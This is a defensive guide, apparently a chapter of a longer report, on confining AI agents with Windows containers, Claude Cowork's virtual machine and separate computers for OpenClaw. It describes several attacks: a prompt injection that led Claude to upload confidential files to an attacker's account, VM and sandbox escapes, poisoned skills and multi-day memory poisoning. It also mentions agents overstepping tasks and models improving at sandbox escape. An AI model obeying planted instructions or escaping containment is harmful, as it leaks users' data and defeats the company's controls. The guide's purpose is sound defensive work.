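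An agent that moves figures between two old accounting programs should run in a session container, if it can have a desktop there. The invoice-page agent doesn't need a desktop. Neither level of isolation adds much protection for the email-sorting agent, because it still has to sign in to the mailbox.

The micro-VM is for when a company doesn't want to rely on the Windows kernel to contain an agent. It uses the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to put a hardware-backed boundary around a very small system. Microsoft built it because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Microsoft recommends micro-VMs for higher-risk work, but they were still experimental when the rest of MXC reached general release. While they remain experimental, a full virtual machine is the better choice for running code from an unknown source. Microsoft also offers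 Windows 365 for Agents, which moves the agent to a cloud computer.

A fourth option suits agents whose tools were written for Linux. Windows can run Linux programs through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), and MXC can use WSL containers to confine them. Administrators can disable these containers or restrict them to approved sources, according to *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, September 2026). Restricting sources helps because a container downloaded from an arbitrary site may already contain malicious code before the agent does anything.

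### Reading a production server's configuration

Microsoft illustrates MXC with a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's repository and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to find out how the site runs. It doesn't need to change that configuration, but without a boundary it may do so to finish faster, breaking the live site.

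Under MXC, the developer puts the repository on the list of folders the agent may change and the configuration on the read-only list. The agent can read the configuration to find, for instance, which version of a database the site uses, but Windows blocks any attempt to change the file. This applies whether the model misinterpreted the task, a plugin is faulty or an attacker has planted instructions in the repository.

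The example covers only unwanted changes, but reading files may do just as much damage, since configuration files often contain database passwords or cloud keys. An agent that finds the database password could connect to the database and delete customer records without changing the configuration. A network rule that blocks the database's address would stop an agent inside the container from connecting. But the password may still leave the laptop, because a coding agent normally sends the contents of files it reads to its AI model. The agent could also copy the password into the website's code by mistake, and the developer might then push that code to the shared repository.

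A read-only rule is therefore safe only for a file that the company is willing to show the agent and its model provider. The developer can prepare a copy of the configuration with placeholders for the passwords and keys. That copy still shows which services the website uses and how they connect, which is usually all the agent needs. If a test requires a working login, the developer can supply one for the staging system.

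Microsoft's example also assumes that the configuration is in a file that MXC can apply its rules to. Many companies keep it on the server or in a cloud service, where an agent would read it over a network connection. MXC may be able to allow or block the connection, but it can't let the agent read through an SSH login while preventing it from writing. CodeReport Global makes the same point about GitHub, Jira and cloud accounts, saying that a local sandbox can't control whether a valid login may change something on a remote service. In those cases the company has to create a read-only login on the service and give it to the agent.

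### From preview to general release

In June 2026, Microsoft warned on the project's GitHub page that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Developers could experiment with the preview, but it was not safe to rely on for protecting a production key. The October release changed much of this, though the evidence is stronger for some features than for others.

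| Feature on Windows | June 2026 preview | October 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Process containers | Available, but not as a security boundary | Generally available |
| Session containers | Experimental, and only in a test version of Windows | Included, with no experimental label |
| Desktop that the agent can operate | Not planned for the first release | Described by Antipov |
| Micro-VMs | Experimental | Still experimental |
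| Denied paths | Unsupported | Part of MXC, but support on Windows is unclear |
| Limits on network destinations | Unsupported, apart from routing traffic through a proxy | Part of MXC, with differences between containers |

CodeReport Global, which summarises Microsoft's own overview, lists process, session and WSL containers and describes only the micro-VMs as experimental. Antipov gives the same account. Session isolation therefore appears to be part of the general release, although both articles are second-hand. Process containers require Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, and Microsoft makes no commitment to support them on older versions. A company with a mixture of laptops has to check their Windows versions before it requires MXC for agents.

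Support for a usable desktop is less certain. Microsoft said in June that the first release would have only non-interactive sessions, in which programs can run but an agent can't use their windows. Antipov writes that a session container now has its own desktop and suits agents that need to interact with applications. Microsoft may well have added the feature over the summer, but the earlier limit came from Microsoft itself, so a company that wants an agent to operate its accounting software should test that exact task before buying anything.

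Denied paths block access to parts of a folder that the agent can otherwise use. They would let a developer give an agent the whole project folder but hide the settings file with the staging key. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) lists them among the available file rules but doesn't specify whether they work on Windows, where they were missing in June. It's better not to depend on them yet. A developer can instead give the agent a fresh clone, which won't contain the untracked settings file.

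The gap in network control seems to be narrowing. The release post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says developers and administrators can define which network destinations an agent may use, and version 1.0 of the toolkit includes a rule that blocks outgoing connections by default. CodeReport Global still advises testing the rules on the chosen container, because support varies. From inside the container, the developer tries to open a harmless file that the policy doesn't allow and to contact a forbidden address. If either attempt works, the container isn't ready for real data.

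General availability doesn't by itself mean that the June warning no longer applies. Microsoft had promised to fix the overly permissive policies before a wider release, so it presumably did, but CodeReport Global cautions against treating the release as a security certification. A commitment to treat an escape from the container as a security flaw and fix it would be a stronger assurance. Microsoft made a similar commitment for the agent workspace in 2025, when it said the workspace rested on recognised security boundaries that it would defend. A company should look for an equally clear statement about the container it intends to use before trusting MXC with anything valuable.

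Employees may already have agents that use MXC. Antipov lists Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the products that support it, and says support for Claude Code is still to come. Antipov adds that a supported product may not use every level of isolation. GitHub made local sandboxes generally available on the same day as MXC, in Copilot CLI, the Copilot application and some Visual Studio Code sessions.

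The product's maker may choose a permissive policy so that fewer tasks fail, as OpenAI did with its own Windows sandbox for Codex. If an MXC policy lets commands read the developer's whole profile, they can still read the production cloud key even though Windows enforces the policy correctly. Central control was also not ready in October, when Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that policies for process containers would come "soon" to Intune, Microsoft's device management service.

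For the developer with the invoice page, the most cautious arrangement on Windows is to install the coding agent in a separate agent profile and use process containers inside it. The container can restrict a test command to the clone and block its network access. If the container's policy is too broad, the command still runs under an account that can't open the developer's SSH key.

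## Claude Cowork and the virtual machine on the employee's computer

Agent profiles, process containers and session containers all rely on the laptop's own kernel to keep an agent away from the employee's files, whereas a virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel. Few employees would set up a VM themselves, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, came with one built in. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list its first preview, for Macs only, on 12 January 2026 and its general release on macOS and Windows on 9 April. Since the preview, Anthropic has moved parts of the agent out of the VM and then moved most sessions off the laptop, so the protection depends on which design an employee is using.

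Suppose an accountant at the developer's company wants to match a quarter's supplier invoices against a spreadsheet of payments. This is typical work for Cowork. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of Cowork use is not software development. Anthropic chose a VM with people who don't program in mind. A programmer can often read a command and judge whether it is safe, but an accountant can't be expected to, so the limits have to work without anyone approving commands.

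### What a virtual machine adds to a separate account

Cowork's local VM runs Linux on a hypervisor, using Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac and Hyper-V on Windows. It has its own files and its own list of running programs. When an agent runs in a second user account instead, the accountant's tax forms are on a disk that the agent's programs can address, and the operating system blocks them from opening the forms. Inside a VM, the agent's programs shouldn't be able to find the forms at all, because the forms aren't on the VM's disk. A careless permission on the home folder, like the one that exposed OneDrive files to an agent on McEachen & Co.'s Mac mini, then makes no difference.

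Kernel flaws also matter less in a VM, because a program that exploits one gains control only of the VM. To reach the laptop, it still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a way through something the VM and the laptop share. Hypervisors have withstood skilled attackers for years, and Anthropic reports that they have been dependable in its products, while components it wrote itself have failed.

The weak point was file sharing between the VM and the laptop. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the VM could see only the folder chosen by the user and Claude's settings folder. In July, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI showed that a local session on a Mac could reach much more. The VM also had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only the VM's administrator was supposed to use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and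 read credentials*. The researchers exploited a Linux flaw to gain administrator access in the VM and could then read and change whatever the Mac's user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

Accomplish AI estimated that roughly 500,000 Mac users were exposed. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but The Next Web warned that people who kept using local sessions were still exposed unless they tightened the configuration. A company that depends on local sessions should ask Anthropic whether the connection is still there.

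The hypervisor didn't fail, but Anthropic had given the VM a route to the whole disk and relied on the Linux kernel inside the VM to block access to it. A VM is supposed to protect the laptop even if that kernel has a flaw. The escape gave the researchers the same access as whoever had signed in to the Mac. An agent profile would have reduced the damage because Cowork would have been running in a separate account, where the researchers would have found mostly the agent's own files.

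### Choosing what the agent can see

Mounting a folder makes it appear inside the VM while its files stay on the laptop. If the accountant connects the invoices folder, programs in the VM can open the invoices, and any changes they save alter the original files.

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only suits the invoices, which the agent has to read but has no reason to change. Read-write suits an empty folder for drafts and reports, where the agent may need to delete files it created. Read-write without deletion suits the payments spreadsheet, which the agent must update but should never delete.

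Cowork asks for permission before it permanently deletes anything, even when the user has turned off other approvals. But an agent that can edit a spreadsheet can still replace correct figures with wrong ones. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends a dedicated working folder and backups of important files.

A symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, can undermine these choices because the operating system normally follows it without telling the user. Suppose the invoices folder contains a link named "archive" that points to the accountant's home folder. If Cowork checks the requested path before following the link, it finds an address inside the invoices folder and allows it. The operating system then follows the link and opens a tax form in the home folder. Cowork therefore has to work out the file's real location before comparing it with the permitted folders.

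An attacker could hide such a link in a downloaded project, or the accountant may have created one years ago for convenience. Inside the VM, a link to the home folder would usually not work. But software on the laptop that opens files for the agent would follow it, so the order of the two steps mattered more once Anthropic moved file handling out of the VM. Companies can also use device management to limit which folders employees may connect.

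### From the VM to the laptop to the cloud

An agent loop is the program that sends the conversation to the AI model, receives the model's next step, carries it out and returns the result. Cowork has run its agent loop in three places.

| | Whole agent in the VM | Loop on the laptop | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the VM | In the employee's account | On Anthropic's servers |
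| Commands and generated code | In the VM | In the VM | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Files in connected folders | Mounted in the VM | The Claude app opens them directly, and code uses the mount | The Claude app sends copies when the session needs them |
| Local MCP servers | In the VM | In the employee's account | In the employee's account, through the Claude app |

The original design of Cowork had the firmest boundary. Claude worked as an ordinary Linux user inside the VM, and no program outside the VM could let a command run outside it. By contrast, Claude Code has a program outside its sandbox that can let a command run unsandboxed.

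If the VM failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop from the VM to the laptop and left code execution in the VM. It considers the security impact "minimal" because the VM still limits the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach.

That is a fair description of the code, since a command that searches the disk for passwords still searches the VM's disk. The argument is weaker for the agent's other tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions now read and write files in connected folders directly on the device, restricted by a permission system within the application. If that system mishandles a symbolic link, the hypervisor can't stop the mistake, because the file tool already runs with the employee's access. In Anthropic's experience, hypervisors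 held and its custom components failed, which is a reason not to treat the two kinds of protection as equal.

A tool that opens and saves files is much easier to check than a command that could do almost anything, so the added risk to the accountant's one folder is probably small. Reliability also matters for security, because people whose VM keeps failing may switch to an agent without one. But the VM now contains only the tool that runs commands, and the agent itself runs outside it. When the VM is unavailable, Cowork can still read files and fetch web pages, but it can't run commands.

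Moving local MCP servers out of the VM was a bigger concession. Anthropic found them hard to audit inside the VM, and VM updates could break the software they depended on. Some also needed to communicate with databases on the laptop, which they couldn't do from inside the VM. On the laptop, they run with the same permissions as any other program the employee starts. If the accountant installs one to query the company's accounting database, it can also open the tax forms, even if the accountant hasn't connected the folder that contains them. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which local servers to allow, and they can turn the servers off through device management.

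In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that organisations that had joined during the preview were still on the older design and would be moved to the new one later. Two companies using Cowork could therefore have had different boundaries.

Cloud sessions arrived with the web and mobile versions on 7 July. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) reported that day that tasks would run in the cloud by default. On 6 October, Anthropic removed the option to run tasks locally from its individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra). Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says users of those plans can finish tasks they had already started on their computers but can't start new ones there. By that date, the architecture overview described local execution as an option kept for existing desktop deployments.

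Companies have more choice about cloud sessions. In late November, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* listed them as on by default for Team plans, where an owner can turn them off, and off by default for Enterprise plans. Anthropic is also merging Cowork with its ordinary chat. *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* states that tasks in the merged version run in the cloud, with no local option. A company that wants to keep the VM on its laptops should find out what happens to local sessions before it turns on the merged version.

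Running code in the cloud is safer for the laptop than running it locally. Each session gets a temporary sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterwards, and a program that breaks out of it doesn't gain access to the accountant's disk. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, which solves the VPN problem that an agent profile doesn't. The logins for connected services such as email are kept outside the sandbox. The filter on outgoing traffic is also outside, so code in the sandbox can't alter it.

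The drawback of a cloud session is that company data leaves the laptop. When the session needs an invoice, the Claude app on the accountant's computer sends a copy to Anthropic's servers. The app can do this only while it is open and only for connected folders, but the cloud session can reach every one of those folders. Scheduled tasks also keep running when the laptop is closed and nobody is watching. Anthropic warns in its safety guide that isolation restricts where the code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

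Anthropic directs individual subscribers to Claude Code in its desktop application if they want their work to stay on the computer. Claude Code there relies on a process sandbox and the user's own judgement, which form a weaker boundary than subscribers would have if they sent their files to Anthropic.

### How files left through an approved address

Cowork's VM blocked most outside addresses from the start, but it had to allow Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. Two days after the January launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use that exception. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and gives Claude a file found online. The file contains hidden instructions for Claude to upload one of the documents to Anthropic's file storage, using a key to the attacker's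 Anthropic account.

Claude followed the instructions. The network filter allowed the request because it went to an approved address, and a loan estimate containing parts of people's social security numbers arrived in the attacker's account. Cowork did not require the user's approval at any point. The VM had worked as designed, since no program escaped from it and no traffic went to a forbidden address.

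PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route, so using a better model wasn't a sufficient defence. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a list of places that Claude could safely contact, but later concluded that each entry gives the agent access to everything the service at that address can do. Anthropic's API, for example, not only answers questions but also stores files for anyone who has an account. Many other services that a company might want to approve also store files for any account holder. A code-hosting or file-sharing site has the same address for the company and for an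 attacker, so a filter that checks only the address can't distinguish between their accounts. Before approving such a service, an administrator should ask whether a stranger could open an account there and use it to collect files.

To fix the leak, Anthropic put a proxy, a program that inspects traffic on its way out, inside the VM. The proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry the token issued to that VM's session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks settings that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs in the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from one made by any other customer's program. But an attacker who gained full control of the VM might be able to interfere with the proxy.

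This fix works because Anthropic runs both the agent and the service. A company can't add the same check to someone else's service unless its operator helps, so it is often simpler to leave that service's address off the list. To match invoices, the accountant's code may not need any outside address except Anthropic's.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar problem. Willison (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Such an email could contain images that load from an outside website, and opening the email could pass data to that website. An attacker could use this to obtain links that download the user's OneDrive files without a login.

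Anthropic notes that Cowork's network rules also don't apply to web search, web fetching or MCP servers, including the extension that lets Claude use the Chrome browser. Web fetching is limited to search results and addresses that the user has shared, which makes it harder to send data out that way, but an MCP server may have no such limit. If an administrator blocks every outside address for the code the agent runs, the agent may still reach the internet through these tools, so administrators should review extensions and connected services too. New rules apply only to sessions that start after the change.

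### What security software can and cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches a computer for signs of attack. It records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, largely by observing the laptop's operating system. This works for an agent profile, because programs in the agent's account and the employee's account run on that same operating system. A VM runs its own operating system, and from outside, all the programs in it look like one hypervisor process. If a malicious component inside the VM collects every invoice into one archive, EDR on the laptop detects little more than a busy VM.

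In SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), the security company Armadin describes how a malicious program already running on a Windows laptop could run commands in Cowork's VM with full control and switch off the network filter. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the laptop.

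Anthropic has a point, since such an attacker can usually read the employee's files anyway. The VM still gives the attacker somewhere to work unobserved, which can prolong a brief intrusion. Armadin advises companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall the Claude application, which removes the service that runs the VM. For companies that keep it, Elastic's detection rule *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* is a partial remedy. It monitors the files from which the VM starts, because a program with the user's rights could replace them and have its own code run in later sessions. EDR can detect changes to those files because they are on the laptop's disk.

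Until recently, Anthropic told customers that EDR couldn't inspect the VM, and the October architecture overview still says so. According to the newer page for Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can run their company's EDR sensor inside the VM, and it reports to the same console as the sensors on employees' laptops. The feature is in beta on macOS and Windows and doesn't cover cloud sessions, which run on computers that the customer doesn't own.

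Cowork can export records of its activity to a company's monitoring system in a standard format called OpenTelemetry. In May, Anthropic described this as a way to retrieve logs after the fact and acknowledged that it fell well short of live monitoring. By November, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* described a real-time stream. The records show which tool the agent used, whether it succeeded, which folders the user had connected, and whether a person approved the action. Each record also includes an identifier for the user's request, so an investigator can trace everything that request triggered.

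By default, logs from current versions leave out the text of prompts, the commands and the paths of individual files. A company investigating a leak would therefore know that Claude ran a command but not which one. Administrators can turn on these details through device management, but the logs will then contain sensitive material. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Cowork shortens any value longer than 512 characters, so the end of a long command may be missing.

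Cowork sends no logs until an administrator sets up a destination. Even then, the logs may not arrive. The program that sends them runs inside the VM, so the network filter silently drops them if the destination isn't on the approved list. The administrator should run a short test session and confirm that the logs appear.

These logs don't replace EDR, because they record the agent's own tool calls. A command that starts 20 other programs may appear as a single event, whereas a sensor inside the VM could observe the programs themselves. Anthropic also says that the logs don't replace the audit logs a company keeps for regulators or auditors. Its separate Compliance API serves that purpose better. The API didn't cover Cowork in June, but Enterprise administrators can now use it to retrieve the content of both cloud and local sessions. They still can't centrally delete the conversation histories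 that local sessions leave on employees' computers.

### Computer use takes place outside the VM

Sometimes the agent needs an application that has no connector, such as an old accounting program. Anthropic's computer use feature, introduced for individual plans in March 2026, lets Claude look at the screen, click and type as a person would. Claude tries connected services first, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither works. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". The VM can't contain these actions because the applications are on the employee's own desktop, with the employee's files open and accounts signed in.

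Claude asks for permission before it uses each application. Anthropic blocks some applications by default, such as share-trading and cryptocurrency platforms, and users can block others. But a single approval can give Claude broad access. If the accountant lets Claude use the Mac's file manager to rename some invoices, Claude can browse every folder the accountant can, including those never connected to Cowork. In the accounting program, it may be able to approve payments as well as look them up. Anthropic has added a warning to Claude Code's version of the feature for applications that give access to files, system settings or a command line, but the user still has to decide whether to approve them.

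Claude's screenshots may also show a payroll sheet that happens to be open. The permissions don't fully separate applications from one another. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in a browser the user never approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the browser window but can't stop the link from opening.

Browsing can cross the boundary of a cloud session in a similar way. Code in the cloud sandbox can't reach the company's private network, but the browser that Claude controls runs on the employee's computer and uses its network connection. If the accountant has connected to the VPN, Claude can probably open internal websites through that browser.

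The page about computer use still lists it as unavailable on business plans, but Anthropic's more recent documentation describes a gradual beta for Team and Enterprise customers. They can use the feature only in the merged version of chat and Cowork, after an owner turns it on. The merged version runs its tasks in the cloud, so a company that adopts computer use this way has an agent on Anthropic's servers operating programs on an employee's desktop, without a local VM.

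The best protection for the accounting program is a login that can prepare payments but not release them, used from an agent profile where no other application is signed in. Computer use requires the computer to be awake with the Claude application open, so the accountant may have to give up the laptop while the agent works. A spare computer may be more practical for long tasks.

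## OpenClaw and the case for a separate computer

Many people first gave an agent its own computer because of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people install and run themselves. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name, and the project became Moltbot and then OpenClaw within one week in January 2026. It works best on a machine that is always on, so enthusiasts bought Mac minis to run it. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* half-jokingly advised security teams to treat a wave of requests for Mac minis as a sign that employees were using such agents.

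Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that by mid-February the project had 200,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and Steinberger had joined OpenAI. Security teams had become alarmed well before then.

### What alarmed security teams

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously. It receives messages from chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, passes them to an AI model the user has chosen, and carries out the steps the model returns. It can also work on a schedule. The developer at the 300-person company might install it to watch for failed tests on the invoice page overnight and propose fixes by morning. On the developer's own laptop, it would by default have the developer's access to all ten resources.

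The agent learns new tasks from skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and installing it amounts to running a stranger's program with the agent's access. *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), cites Koi Security scans that found 341 malicious skills on 1 February and 824 on 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or Google Workspace tools and installed a program that steals passwords from Macs. In late June, Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported a further batch that included two password stealers for Macs.

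OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory, which lets an attacker spread an attack over several days. In an example from IMDA, the attacker plants one instruction to gather all the data for a financial report in one place "for efficiency", and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each instruction looks reasonable alone, but the next time the agent prepares a report, it sends the company's figures to the attacker. Restarting the agent doesn't help, because the instructions are still in its memory.

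The agent's files also hold the keys and tokens for every connected service. In February, someone offered to sell access to a chief executive's OpenClaw, according to a VentureBeat report relayed by Claw Times. The seller promised the executive's conversations with the agent, the company's production database and the keys to a trading account. The offer was plausible because this OpenClaw kept its records in unencrypted text files, though sellers of stolen data do exaggerate.

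By default, only programs on the same computer can open the gateway's control page, but many users wanted to reach their agent from anywhere. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by Cruz for the security company Bitsight, describes two common workarounds. Some people installed a proxy that accepted outside connections and passed them on. OpenClaw then treated every visitor as a local user, which could let anyone in without a password. Others switched off a check on the visitor's device. OpenClaw still asked for a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a".

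### How many gateways were on the internet

Several companies scan the public internet for exposed services. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* recorded growth from about 1,000 gateways to more than 21,000 in under a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard's first count was nearly twice as high. CyberDesserts ran a new Censys search at the end of March, described in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

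| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages recognised by their titles |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | All distinct instances seen over 13 days |
| SecurityScorecard | February, first count | 40,214 | Instances at 28,663 internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard | February, peak | 135,000 | Instances recognised by their responses |
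| Censys search by CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that responded to a scan that day or the day before |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, but it compares figures from two companies' scanners. Censys's count nearly tripled between January and March, although Censys identified OpenClaw differently in each search. Exposure probably rose through February and then fell, but nobody consistently measured by how much.

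Censys found that most exposed gateways still required a token for access. Infosecurity Magazine gives SecurityScorecard's figure for the share with known flaws as 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts it at 35.4%. Even the lower figure would mean that an attacker could take over the access of thousands of agents.

About half of the instances in the March search were on servers rented from three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Their owners had already put the agent on a separate computer, which kept it off their laptops but put its control page on a machine that anyone could find. A rented server needs a firewall or a private connection from the start. A company's scan of its own addresses won't find an OpenClaw instance that an employee runs with work logins on a personal cloud account.

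### The advice from Microsoft and Singapore

In February 2026, Microsoft told companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and to keep it off ordinary workstations. It reasoned that the agent takes in code from strangers through skills and instructions from strangers through messages and web pages, then acts on both with valid logins. A company should therefore assume that the agent will eventually process something malicious, and plan to contain the damage and recover from it.

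A company that still wanted to try OpenClaw was to install it on a dedicated VM or a separate physical device that nobody used for daily work. The agent was to have its own accounts, without administrator rights, and access only to nonsensitive data. The company had to check the agent's memory regularly for unexpected rules or newly trusted sources, back up its files, and be ready to rebuild the machine at any time.

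Rebuilding matters because an attack may leave no malicious program for a virus scan to find. In Microsoft's example, a developer installs a poisoned skill, which copies the agent's tokens and alters its scheduled tasks. The attacker then uses valid logins to work through the company's normal services, while an altered task runs every night. Microsoft therefore recommends reinstalling regularly, and immediately after any strange behaviour.

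Restoring OpenClaw from a backup can also restore an attack. Its workspace folder contains the agent's memory but not its credentials, and the folder above it contains both. If an attacker planted an instruction in the memory last week, restoring yesterday's copy of either folder brings the instruction back. It's safer to use a copy from before the attack or to read the files first, which is feasible because OpenClaw stores its memory as plain text.

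Wiping the computer also doesn't undo changes the attacker made to the company's online accounts. If the attacker used the agent's login to give another application access to a mailbox, that application keeps its access. A sensible order is to disconnect the machine, cancel the agent's logins, check its accounts for new permissions, and only then reinstall from a clean image and issue new logins. The company should save the logs before reinstalling, since wiping the disk would destroy them. IMDA warns that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart.

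Singapore's guidance, published on 14 May, reaches much the same conclusions, though not independently, because IMDA drew on the experience of Microsoft, Grab, Tencent and others. Microsoft suggested that most companies might do best not to deploy OpenClaw at all, but IMDA wants people to experiment, as long as they keep the agent away from critical systems and sensitive data.

| Question | Microsoft, February 2026 | IMDA, May 2026 |
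|---|---|---|
| Where should the agent run? | A dedicated VM or separate physical device | A dedicated device or separate cloud instance |
| Is a VM enough? | Yes, if it is fully isolated | Perhaps not without further safeguards |
| Which logins should it use? | Dedicated ones with few rights | Dedicated ones that the agent itself never sees |
| How many agents? | No specific advice | Several, each with a narrow role |
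| When should the company rebuild? | Regularly, and after strange behaviour | After a compromise or strange behaviour |

IMDA warns that containers and VMs may not isolate an agent well enough because containers share the host's kernel. That reason doesn't apply to VMs, which have their own kernels. Caution about VMs is still sound, though, because a VM with unrestricted internet access and an employee's logins can leak everything those logins give access to without anyone breaking out of it. IMDA recommends adding limits on outgoing traffic, separate identities and audit logs.

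IMDA also wants those controls placed where the agent can't change them. An agent that has taken over its computer can switch off a firewall running there, but not one on the company's network. IMDA advises testing the controls by asking the agent to do something forbidden, such as opening a file it isn't allowed to access.

### What has changed since February

OpenClaw is considerably safer than it was during the first rush to adopt it. By October, OpenClaw's *Security* described a gateway that accepts only local connections on an ordinary installation, and most chat channels answer strangers with a pairing code instead of carrying out their requests. But the gateway in container images accepts outside connections by default, so a company that installs OpenClaw in a container has to set up a password and firewall itself.

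The August release, which the project also calls OpenClaw 2.0, improved the approval system. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, a user's approval now applies to the exact command and, for a script, to the exact contents the user reviewed, so an attacker can't swap in a different script afterwards. Secrets can reach supported services without appearing in text that the AI model reads. TechSpot reported that the sandbox was still off by default. The new store for secrets doesn't encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

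OpenClaw's record of flaws has improved too. According to IMDA, the tracking service OpenCVE had listed more than 400 published vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April, over ten of them critical, though a project this popular attracts many people looking for flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a later review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. OpenClaw has fixed those that needed action. The review also showed that software must enforce a withdrawn permission even on a task already under way, so in an emergency it's wise to stop the agent's computer as well as cancel its access.

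On Windows, OpenClaw can now use MXC, Microsoft's system for confining an agent's code. Microsoft announced in June that the gateway and the component that acts on the computer could run under MXC, and OpenClaw's *Mxc plugin* describes an add-on that runs individual commands in a process container. Steinberger said that "you can totally run OpenClaw inside your company now", according to TechYes' *Microsoft makes it more secure to run OpenClaw on Windows*. That was premature, because Microsoft was still warning developers not to rely on MXC as a security boundary. The claim is easier to defend since MXC's general release in October, at least for an agent with few skills and no valuable logins.

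MXC can limit which files a malicious skill opens, but it can't stop the agent from misusing a mailbox it has permission to use. The OpenClaw project assumes one trusted user per gateway. For people who don't trust one another, it recommends separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate accounts or computers. Ten developers shouldn't share one OpenClaw that holds all their logins, because any of them, or anyone who deceives the agent, could use the others' access. A separate computer is still the better choice for an agent that runs day and night and installs skills from the internet.

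### Two managed forms of the separate computer

A company with 300 employees won't want a Mac mini under every desk. Windows 365 for Agents, generally available since June 2026, gives the agent a Cloud PC, which is a Windows computer that runs in Microsoft's data centres. The IT department manages it through Intune, which many companies also use for their laptops. The department can give the agents' computers their own security baseline (a standard set of protective settings) without imposing the same limits on employees. For example, it could block file-sharing sites on every agent's computer but still let employees use those sites.

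Microsoft describes the Cloud PC as disposable. If an attacker takes control of it, the company can delete it and start another while the developer's laptop keeps working. Microsoft also plans to add MXC to these machines. MXC could then stop a test command from reaching the agent's other files, while the Cloud PC isolates the whole agent from the laptop.

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a two-phase design that companies can build themselves, either on their own servers with Red Hat software or in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agent runs in a VM that the company controls, and the employee's laptop only displays the work.

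1. In the first phase, each user gets a separate VM and signs in to it through the company's normal login. The network blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved services. A person must approve any action that changes a company system, such as merging code or updating a ticket, and the logs go to a central store.
2. The second phase adds controls inside the VM. A sandbox restricts the agent's files and commands under rules that the company signs, so the agent can't quietly rewrite them. A proxy keeps the real passwords and keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. The system also checks that the rules are working before each action.

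For the invoice-page task, the developer would open the VM from the laptop, and the agent would edit its own copy of the repository and run the tests there. The VM might be able to contact only the AI model, the code server and the staging system. When the agent finished, the developer would review the changes and approve the merge. This is a good point to require approval because developers normally review code then. If the agent asked for permission every few minutes, the developer would probably start clicking through the requests, as Anthropic's testers did.

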